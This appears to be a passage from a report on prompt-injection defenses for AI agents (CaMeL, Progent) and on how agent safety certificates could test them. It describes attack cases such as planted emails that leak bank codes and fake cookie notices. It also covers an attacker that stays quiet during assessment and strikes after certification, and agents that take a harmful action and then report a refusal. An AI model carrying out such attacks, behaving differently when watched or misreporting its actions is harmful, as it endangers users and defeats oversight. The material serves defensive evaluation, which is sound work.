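Sometimes no rule can block an attack without also blocking legitimate work. Ma and colleagues sorted 57 of AgentDojo's user tasks by how much the request leaves to outside content. In 36 of them, the user names the action but leaves a detail, such as the amount or the recipient, to be read from a file or message. For example, a user may ask the agent to pay a bill using the account number printed on it. A rule against paying accounts named in untrusted files would block every genuine bill along with the forged ones. CaMeL can ask the user to approve the payment, but then safety depends on a person noticing a wrong account number, and people who see many such requests tend to approve them out of habit.

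An attacker can also choose which of the plan's existing branches the agent takes. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their plans need branches for routine obstacles like cookie notices, which an attacker can imitate. A fake cookie notice fooled the agent despite redundant checks.

CaMeL isn't designed to protect the text that the user reads. If a planted email causes the assistant to include a fake new phone number for the bank in its summary, the user may call it and read out the code. The assistant will then have caused the loss without making any forbidden tool calls.

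The software can also leak private information. Suppose a plan visits an outside web page only if a private message mentions a merger. The page's owner learns about the merger from the visit, even if the agent sends no private text. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* reports that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two similar leaks in their own system, one through error messages that an attacker could trigger. They concluded that the system was vulnerable to side channels. An ordinary programming mistake in the interpreter could do more damage, because everything else relies on the interpreter.

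### How much work can the agent still do?

*Adaptive Evaluation* gives CaMeL's headline result on AgentDojo as 77% of tasks completed, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, with nearly three times the token use. That is a modest loss in performance for a guarantee, but Ma and colleagues measured a much larger loss. With five smaller or cheaper models, the agent completed 26% to 53% of tasks with CaMeL and 63% to 90% without it. Their tasks differ because they left out the workspace environment, and smaller models may also write worse plans.

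AgentDojo suits this kind of defense because its tasks rarely require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 such tasks out of 97, and *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of six such tasks. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn's own benchmark require replanning, as when a shop's checkout page requires the customer to log in first. CaMeL completed none of them with any of the four models in the main comparison. Its attack success rate was also zero, as it would be for any agent that gets nothing done. Missing rules may explain part of the failure, since Ma and colleagues note that CaMeL needs an extensive set written for each environment.

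The instruction "Do what this email asks" is the extreme case. The user has deliberately let outside text determine the action, so an agent whose design forbids this can only refuse or ask the user.

### Progent: permissions that change during the task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025) developed Progent to handle such requests with rules that can change as the agent works. Each rule permits or forbids calls to a tool with particular arguments, and Progent blocks any call that no rule permits.

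In an example from the Progent paper, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. A language model reads the request and writes the first set of rules, which permits only a search for that email. The tasks on the list are to summarize recent emails and post the summary to the user's Slack account, so the model proposes rules that permit reading mail and posting to Slack. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, determines that the new rules permit more than the old ones, so the change needs approval. When the agent later learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name. Because this change permits less, Progent applies it automatically.

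One of the recent emails contains an instruction to send the whole inbox to a stranger. If the agent follows it, Progent blocks the call because no rule permits sending email. If the instruction also causes the model that writes the rules to permit sending email, the solver still flags the change, and the approver can refuse it.

Shi and colleagues prove that the set of permitted calls never grows without approval. They don't prove that the initial rules were right or that the approver chose wisely. They also exclude attacks that use only the permissions a task needs, and attacks on the agent's text.

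On AgentDojo, Progent reduced the success rate of static attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. But in that experiment the software approved every proposed expansion, to imitate a careless user. The proven guarantee therefore contributed nothing, and the low rate came from the judgment of the model that wrote the rules. The rate was zero when a human reviewed the rules, though the experiment assumed a reviewer with strong security awareness. Only 6% of rule changes needed approval, so a careful reviewer would have little to read.

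### Policy-based controls under adaptive attack

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) correctly reports that *Adaptive Evaluation* attacked Progent with a single template and that the defense held, but it is wrong to call this the only published adaptive test of a policy-based control.

The test used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model. Averaged over three AgentDojo environments, the static attack succeeded in 25.8% of cases without Progent and 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack, which disguised the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorized, succeeded in 2.6%. An adaptive attack that does worse than the static one is a weak test. The paper suggests that the disguise probably made the instruction less compelling to the agent. Progent also cut the share of user tasks completed under static attack from 45% to 27%.

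According to the same paper, Shi and colleagues had already run adaptive tests of Progent. They tried one automated search and two handwritten attacks on the model that updates the rules, again with every expansion approved. The success rate rose only slightly.

Ma and colleagues ran the broadest of these tests. Their attacker, a language model, rewrote each planted text up to six times, and its only feedback was how often each version worked. The table shows the results for an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard is the filter that best resisted Nasr and colleagues' attacks, and DRIFT combines a plan with a model that judges departures from it.

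| Defense | Tasks completed without attack | Static attack success, per case | Adaptive attack success, per case |
| - | - | - | - |
| None | 67% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 44% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | 49% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | 63% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| CaMeL | 26% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The adaptive rate can be lower than the static one because Ma and colleagues did not let their attacker reuse an existing text. A real attacker would use whichever attack worked better.

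A buyer who looked only at the static column would have preferred PIGuard to Progent. Across all five models, adaptive attacks succeeded in 0.5% to 7.7% of cases against Progent and at most 1.8% against CaMeL. All the successes against CaMeL were in the travel environment. Shi and colleagues note that two of the attacker's goals there are only to steer the agent toward another legitimate hotel, which may require no forbidden action. If those goals account for the successes, the attacks succeeded without breaking CaMeL's guarantee.

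Another design in this family has done less well. *A2M* (2026) tested an optimized attack on a control modeled on FIDES, which also tracks where data came from. The attack succeeded 11% to 23% of the time, depending on the attacker's goal. The paper cautions that this was one configuration and not the original FIDES.

Controls outside the model have thus held up much better than filters, but they were tested against weaker attackers. Six rewrites is far fewer than the 800 queries per scenario that Nasr and colleagues allowed, and Ma and colleagues' attacker did not look for side channels or interpreter faults.

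### Actions that no control checks

A rule can stop an action only if the action passes the point where the software applies the rule. Toyoda and colleagues list 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight arrangements of controls, including one with no control. From the designs, they worked out which controls check which paths. Five paths escape every control outside the kernel, the core of the operating system that handles files, processes and network connections:

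- file or network operations that a tool's own code performs directly;
- requests to another program on the same machine;
- jobs left with the system's scheduler;
- background processes that keep running after the tool call ends;
- requests that a tool server sends back to the agent.

They then ran 15 fixed actions through real controls, with no model involved, and compared each control's log with what a sensor in the kernel recorded. One setup combined the agent's own permission checks with a gateway, a checkpoint for traffic to remote tools. This setup checked all seven tool calls but none of the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting processes and opening network connections. ActPlane, a control inside the kernel, checked seven of those eight actions but none of the tool calls. Going by these counts, the two together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

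The 15 actions covered only four of the 15 paths, so most of the findings about paths come from analysis. "Checked" means that a control examined the action, not that it decided correctly.

How much this matters depends on the agent. An email assistant with a few narrow tools may be unable to start a background process, but a coding agent with a command line can easily start one. A proof about the coding agent's tool calls would not cover what that process does afterwards.

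### What an assessor can verify

A design turns some questions about the model's behavior into questions about software, which an assessor can answer by reading the code and settings or by proof. Someone still has to attack the system to answer the others.

| Claim | What inspection or proof can settle | What still needs attackers |
| - | - | - |
| The assistant cannot send email | Whether any tool or account permission allows it | Whether data can get out another way, such as a web request |
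| Outside text cannot add steps to the plan | Which text reaches the planner, and whether the interpreter follows the plan | Whether the planned steps can be turned to harm |
| The rules forbid a certain kind of call | A solver can check every possible call | Whether permitted calls can be combined harmfully |
| Every action passes a check | Known paths, by comparing logs with kernel records | Paths that nobody listed |
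| The user approves risky actions | Whether the request for approval always appears | Whether people refuse a well-disguised request |
| Summaries are not misleading | Very little | Nearly everything |

The IBM 4758, a device that stored banks' keys, shows why the case in the third row needs testing by attackers. Attackers combined operations that each looked sensible, and someone reading the rules one at a time could easily miss the combination.

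An assessor can test such a design by letting attackers choose the tool calls directly, as if they already controlled the model, and seeing what damage the rules permit. This takes less effort than searching for a wording that fools the model, and the result doesn't depend on how easily the current model is fooled. It doesn't test the people who approve requests or believe summaries, so testing them still requires realistic messages and real users.

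## What would a meaningful agent safety certificate have to test?

If the email assistant can send mail, a reviewer usually can't tell from its code and settings alone whether a stranger's email could make it leak a bank code. A certificate that covers this risk has to report what happened when someone attacked the assistant, with enough detail for a buyer to judge how hard the attacker tried.

### The AMTSO guidelines

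The Anti-Malware Testing Standards Organization (AMTSO), whose members include security companies and testing laboratories, has addressed part of this problem. Its *Guidelines for Testing of Agentic Security Products* (2026) covers products that protect agents, such as a filter for incoming text or a gateway that checks tool calls. AMTSO adopted and published the guidelines on September 2, according to its *Documents* page, so some details may have changed since the June 18 draft.

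Suppose a vendor sells a filter for the email assistant. Under the draft, a tester would handle each attack roughly like this:

1. Run the attack with the filter off, and confirm that the assistant sends the bank code to an address the tester controls.
2. Reset the assistant and its mailbox, switch the filter on and run the attack again.
3. Check from logs and the receiving address whether the code got out, and record the outcome.
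4. Repeat the run if the model's behavior varies, and report the spread of outcomes.
5. Ideally, switch the filter off and run the attack once more, in case the model has changed in the meantime.

The first step prevents a common exaggeration of a filter's effect. Suppose the model alone always ignores 95 of 100 attack emails, and the filter stops one of the other five. The vendor could report that the protected assistant resisted 96% of attacks. AMTSO's rule counts only the five attacks that work without the filter, and the filter stopped 20% of those.

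If the model refuses an attack during a scored run, the tester records a model refusal and gives the filter no credit. A certificate for the whole assistant should count refusals as protection, because the user is just as safe as if the filter had blocked the attack. The tester should still list them separately, since the developer may lose that protection by switching models.

AMTSO prefers observable evidence, such as network traffic or a changed file, to the vendor's own reports. The agent's reply is also a poor guide to what it did. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's toolkits frequently carried out a harmful action and only then refused to do it, so a tester who read only the replies would have recorded a refusal.

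The draft's main omission is the adaptive attacker. The draft includes manipulation over several messages and attempts to probe a guardrail, but it doesn't require an attack budget or require the tester to revise an attack that the product has blocked. A laboratory could follow the draft closely and still use only static attacks that work on the unprotected agent, like those in the tests that gave PIGuard and MELON perfect scores.

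### Nine requirements

Each requirement in the table addresses a failure of an earlier test or certificate. The last column shows how far the AMTSO draft meets each requirement.

| Requirement | Failure it answers | AMTSO draft |
| - | - | - |
| A stated threat model | Accenture's published examples include hostile users but no strangers' emails | Partly: lists routes of attack, but no limits on knowledge or resources |
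| The whole deployed system | Certifiers of USB drives left out the program that checked the password | Yes |
| Adaptive attackers, human and automated, with a declared budget | Twelve defenses, most with near-perfect scores, fell to revised attacks | No |
| Scenarios the developer has not seen | Filters did worse on texts from unfamiliar sources | Partly: warns against overfitting and asks for the scenarios' origin |
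| Success plotted against attempts | Attackers in Security Arena won 3 battles in the first round and 108 within 15 | No |
| Results by severity of harm | CAISI's average hid large differences between data theft and other goals | Partly: classifies severity but doesn't yet weight it |
| Useful work and false alarms | PIGuard nearly halved the tasks that one agent completed | Yes |
| New tests after changes | A developer can replace the model the day after a test | No |
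| An expiry date | Certificates for the USB drives stayed valid after SySS had opened them | No |

### Which system, against whom?

For the email assistant, the threat model would be the stranger who wants a bank code and practices on a purchased copy of the product. A different attacker, such as a company that supplies one of the assistant's tools, would require a separate test. Chen and colleagues found that instructions hidden in tool descriptions or skills (packages of instructions that an agent loads for certain tasks) worked more often than instructions in ordinary content such as emails.

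A certificate would have to test an agent's components together, because an attack can be spread across several of them. In one of Chen and colleagues' scenarios, an email adds an item to the user's to-do list to change the emergency contact. A Slack message adds another, to pay a deposit to the emergency contact. A calendar note then prompts the agent to work through the list. Each step looks routine, but together they send the user's money to the attacker.

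The same guardrail can also perform very differently with another model. *Evolution Under Fire* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) included Progent, the guardrail whose permissions change during a task, in its comparison. Attacks succeeded in 12% of cases when Progent protected GPT-4o-mini and in 91% when it protected Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Without Progent, attacks on the Qwen agent succeeded in only 32% of cases, so something probably went wrong in combining the two. A customer could make the same mistake, and a certificate for Progent alone would not reveal it.

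Attacks on an assistant's memory are harder to test. An email that arrives on Monday may plant a false note in the assistant's memory that changes what it does on Friday. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. AMTSO's draft suggests leaving memory attacks to supplementary tests for now. Until testers have better methods, a certificate could cover the assistant with its memory switched off, or list memory attacks as untested.

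Adaptive attackers write new texts during the test, so the developer can't have trained the agent on them. The goals and mailboxes should be new as well. The tester can choose them after the developer has committed to the version to be tested, which also keeps the developer from trying many versions on the same scenarios.

### How good are the attackers?

A certificate needs to test an agent against both human and automated attackers. People succeeded in scenarios where Nasr and colleagues' automated search failed, but software can run hundreds of campaigns under the same conditions, and few laboratories could afford to pay people to do that.

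The declared budget should include the number of attempts, the time, the computing power, the attackers' experience, the model and software they used, and what they knew about the guardrails. *Agentic Security* (2026), which deals with security testing by language models, recommends labeling any class of attack for which testing was cut short. Otherwise, a buyer may assume that the tester tried everything when the money had run out.

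A failed attack is informative only if the same attacker would probably have beaten a weaker agent. In Kaur's example, an automated attacker beats weak agents in 90% of campaigns and robust ones in 10%, so a failed campaign is nine times as likely with a robust agent as with a weak one. An agent would have to pass about 4,400 prompts in a fixed suite without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that its failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the attacker beats weak agents 90% of the time and robust ones 85%, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as likely with a robust agent, and if the attacker never beats either kind, a failed campaign provides no evidence about which kind was tested.

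The tester should therefore run the same attackers against a reference agent with known weaknesses and publish the result. The card industry's council does something similar when it tests scanning companies on a flawed website. Running the attackers against the certified agent with its guardrails off, as AMTSO recommends, shows how much the guardrails contribute.

### Count campaigns, not attempts

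Suppose 30 people separately attack the assistant, each with 200 attempts to make it send out a bank code, and none succeeds. Each person revised the attack in response to earlier failures, so their 200 attempts count as one attack. That makes 30 failed attacks, although the company could advertise 6,000. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, likewise treats an adaptive attack as one trial with its own budget.

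If an attack campaign fails in all 30 trials, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 10% on its chance of success, at 95% confidence. Solving (1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05 gives the exact bound, p = 9.5%.

Counting attempts would give a bound of 3/6,000, or 0.05%, but that bound applies to a single attempt. Over a campaign of 200 independent attempts, a 0.05% chance would add up to about 10%. If attackers learn as they go, the chance per attempt changes during the campaign, and the 0.05% bound no longer holds.

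| Campaigns without a success | Attempts, at 200 each | Upper bound per campaign |
| - | - | - |
| 10 | 2,000 | 26% |
| 30 | 6,000 | 10% |
| 100 | 20,000 | 3% |
| 300 | 60,000 | 1% |

These bounds assume that the campaigns are independent, the attackers and goals are a fair sample of those named in the threat model, the assistant stays the same throughout, and the tester notices every success. The independence assumption is easily violated. If five people run six campaigns each and the correlation between one person's campaigns is 0.2, the 30 campaigns provide only as much information as about 15 independent ones, and the bound rises to 18%.

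Sharing notes makes attackers stronger, as it would for real criminals, but it also means their results are no longer independent. A tester can allow sharing within a team and count the team's work as one campaign with a larger budget.

The bound applies to a single campaign, and a popular product will face many. If 1,000 attackers each have a 1% chance of success, about ten will succeed.

A certificate should also show what share of attack campaigns had succeeded after one attempt, ten attempts and so on up to the test's limit. A company that blocks a sender after ten suspicious emails can look at the figure for ten, provided the attacker can't change addresses. If the share is still rising at the last attempt, more campaigns would probably succeed if the attacker had more attempts.

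### Harm and usefulness

The AMTSO draft sorts attacks into four levels of severity, from low to critical, and asks testers to publish their criteria. It leaves the weighting of those levels to future versions. A certificate that reports each level separately doesn't need weights. With a single weighted score, an assistant could make up for leaking a bank code by resisting many minor attacks.

An attack's severity rating should depend on what happens to the user, regardless of how the attack works. An attack that puts a false phone number for the user's bank in the assistant's summary therefore deserves a high rating, even though the assistant took no forbidden action.

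Testers need to measure how much useful work an agent completes both with and without an attack. Wang and colleagues tested AgentWatcher, a guardrail that monitors agents for injections, on 560 attack cases with GPT-4o-mini. No attack succeeded. On ordinary tasks, the protected agent completed 23 of 60, compared with 27 for the unprotected one. But under attack it completed only 53 of 560 tasks, compared with 202 without the guardrail, so an attack that failed to hijack the agent could still often stop it from doing its job.

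Wang and colleagues required their defenses to keep at least 80% of the original agent's successes on each measure of usefulness. A certificate could set a similar minimum. The tester would also count false alarms on harmless requests that resemble attacks, such as an accountant asking the assistant to forward a month of invoices to a new auditor.

### Retests and expiry

If the assistant gets a new model, the tester should repeat the whole attack test. A change to its instructions, tools, permissions, memory or filter may need less testing. After a small change, the tester could rerun old attacks to catch regressions and then run 30 new automated campaigns. If the change had raised the success rate per campaign to 10%, there would be about a 96% chance that at least one of the 30 would succeed.

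A certificate should expire even if the agent never changes, because attackers improve. No test can catch an attacker who waits until the agent is certified before doing anything. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) considers such an attacker, who already has a way to influence the agent, for instance by running a tool it uses. During the test, the tool responds exactly as an honest supplier's would, so the tester has nothing to detect.

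Singh proves that such an attacker can cause, on average, at least this many additional harmful events after certification:

H × (v − c) × (1 − γ)

H is the number of tasks the agent carries out without further checks, v is the rate of harmful events when the attack is active, c is the rate without an attack, and 1 − γ is the minimum chance that an unattacked agent receives the certificate. If the agent carries out 1,000 unchecked tasks, the active attack works half the time, no harm occurs without an attack, and the chance of certification is 95%, the result is 475 harmful events. A stricter statistical test before certification wouldn't reduce this number if good agents were still equally likely to pass. A shorter unchecked period or guardrails that lower v would reduce it.

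In Singh's test on AgentDojo's banking tasks, starting the attack after certification caused 1.98 additional violations over four tasks (95% interval 1.67 to 2.29). In another experiment, a language model directing the attack used unreliable hints to estimate the probability that certification had already happened. Its estimates averaged 7% during the assessment and 74% afterwards. Attackers might recognize a scheduled retest in the same way and pause for it, so at least some retests should be unannounced.

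Monitoring the agent in use works better against this attacker, provided the certifier can withdraw the certificate. In Singh's experiment, it cut violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the attacker could see the monitor's rule. Violations fell partly because stopping the agent meant it carried out fewer tasks. In *The times, they are a-changing*, a post on the blog of Cisco's security research group, Liles (2026) proposes continuous independent assurance for security products in general because attackers now exploit new flaws quickly.

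None of this evidence supports a particular expiry period. Three months would match AIUC's quarterly tests and would limit how long a buyer relies on results from old attacks.

### A sample certificate

The following certificate for the email assistant is invented, including all its results.

| Item | Entry |
| - | - |
| System | Email assistant 4.2, with a listed model version, instructions, tools, permission rules and filter; memory off |
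| Attacker | A stranger who can email the user, owns a copy of the product and knows how its guardrails work, but not what the user will ask |
| Budget per campaign | 200 attempts, including practice on the attacker's own copy; five working days; $500 of computing |
| Who attacked | A named attack program, and 30 experienced security testers working alone |
| Unseen material | Goals and mailboxes chosen after the developer fixed the version |
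| Strength of the program | Won 52 of 60 campaigns against the reference agent, and 33 of 60 against this assistant with its guardrails off |
| Useful work | 168 of 200 tasks without an attack (176 with guardrails off); 158 of 200 under attack |
| False alarms | 6 of 500 harmless requests blocked |
| Not tested | Instructions hidden in images, malicious tool suppliers, stolen passwords, flaws in the mail server |
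| Valid | December 7, 2026 to March 7, 2027; ends early if any listed component changes or someone steals a bank code within the budget |

The results show how many campaigns had succeeded after a given number of attempts.

| Attacker's goal | Attackers | Campaigns | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts | Upper bound at 200 |
| - | - | - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Obtain a bank code (critical) | Program | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1% |
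| Obtain a bank code (critical) | People | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Obtain private mail (high) | Program | 60 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12% |
| Put a false bank phone number in a summary (high) | Program | 60 | 2 | 7 | 15 | 24 | 51% |

The company could truthfully advertise that nobody obtained a bank code in 330 campaigns. The buyer would also learn that the evidence about skilled people is ten times weaker than the evidence about the program, and that users shouldn't trust phone numbers in the assistant's summaries. The success rate of attacks on those phone numbers was still rising at 200 attempts.

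Each bound has 95% confidence on its own. The chance that at least one of the four is too low could be as high as 20%, so a stricter certificate would use wider bounds.

### Cost and skilled testers

Serious attack tests take a lot of labor and money. Chen and colleagues' platform took 17 specialists more than 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus $120,000 in model usage fees. But most of that work produced things other testers can reuse, including over 50 simulated services such as email and payment systems, and the platform is open source.

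A single certificate would cost much less. If one automated attempt costs 20 cents, the 300 campaigns against the bank code would cost $12,000. Thirty people working for one week, at an assumed $4,000 each, would add $120,000. A weak agent would be cheaper to test because it would fail early. If 20% of campaigns succeed, the tester would need to run about five on average to find the first success.

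These sums are reasonable for an assistant with access to millions of mailboxes, but not for a small company's internal tool. The company could instead remove the tool's permission to send mail, or use a design like CaMeL that limits what planted text can do, and ask an assessor to confirm the limits. The certificate would cover less, but the company could afford it.

Money doesn't solve the shortage of testers. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, reports that there are still few experts with both skill in testing models and deep knowledge of a particular risk, and calls for accreditation and training. Public competitions can find talented people who don't work for a laboratory. Attack programs can also reuse the attacks people discover. Chen and colleagues' program draws on a library of more than 200 strategies, so experts could concentrate on finding new ones.

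### Comparing and repeating results

Two certificates are hard to compare if different people attacked the two products. *AgentSecBench* (2026) solves this by giving every defense exactly the same tasks and attacks, but it leaves out attackers who adapt over several turns. With adaptive attackers, the attack texts have to differ from product to product, but testers can keep the attack program, its model and its budget constant.

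The reference agent helps buyers compare certificates when the attackers change. If this year's program beats the reference agent in 52 of 60 campaigns and next year's beats it in all 60, a buyer can see that next year's certificates are harder to earn. Scores from the two years still can't be converted exactly, because a program may improve more against some agents than others. Results from human attackers are even less comparable, so buyers should treat them mainly as a search for weaknesses that the program missed.

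Testers also can't repeat a campaign exactly, because a model's outputs are partly random. They can still save each successful attack, restore the mailbox to its earlier state and rerun the attack several times. A second laboratory can check the overall rate by running new campaigns under the same rules. If one laboratory succeeds in 6 of 300 campaigns and the other in 45 of 300, chance can't plausibly explain the difference, and at least one certificate omits something important about the test.

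### Publishing attacks and containing the test

Publishing a working attack would put users at risk, including users of other products. Wang and colleagues developed 82 attacks against particular agent setups, and 43 of them also worked on all four of the other setups they tried. The certificate should therefore group attacks into families and publish only the success rate for each family. The developer would receive the full text of the attacks, which it needs to fix the agent.

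Complete secrecy would also be a mistake. APACS approved the Ingenico payment terminal based on a secret report, so outsiders could not check the laboratory's work. In its draft, AMTSO asks testers to keep the raw texts and logs long enough for disputes and independent verification. A second laboratory bound by the same confidentiality rules could then review them.

The test itself can do damage. An attack program might send real emails to strangers, and a hijacked assistant might delete someone's files. AMTSO's draft requires invented data and services that the tester controls. For riskier tests, in which agents can run code or use networks, the Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, recommends limited permissions, credentials that the tester can revoke quickly, and a rehearsed emergency shutdown.

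The guidance also warns against relying on prompts alone to control an agent under test. *Agentic Security* explains that an instruction to stay within the test's limits changes what a model tends to do but doesn't stop a command from running. A separate program therefore has to check each command.

Running a test in a contained simulation makes it less realistic, because a simulated mailbox may lack a flaw that the real service has. The tester can search for attacks in the simulation and then try the most promising ones on the live product, using accounts created for testing.

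### When the budget becomes the target

If every certificate allows 200 attack attempts, developers will try to build agents that withstand 200. Some defenses, such as blocking a sender after repeated suspicious messages, would also help users. Others would work only in the test. For example, an assistant might block the tester's account after 150 attempts, but a real attacker could keep opening new accounts.

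The tester can make this harder by continuing a random sample of campaigns to 2,000 attempts, letting some attackers change accounts, and regularly replacing the attack program. The developer wouldn't know in advance which campaigns would be continued.

Preparing for adaptive attacks may also be more useful than preparing for a fixed suite. Wang and colleagues ran two automated searches for better defenses with the same starting point and budget, but gave only one of them new adaptive attacks to learn from. Among defenses at least as useful as the best earlier one, the lowest attack success rate on the original test was 17 in 560 for the search that had the new attacks and 146 in 560 for the one that did not. GPT-5 wrote all the new attacks, so the resulting defenses may still be weak against an attacker that uses different strategies.
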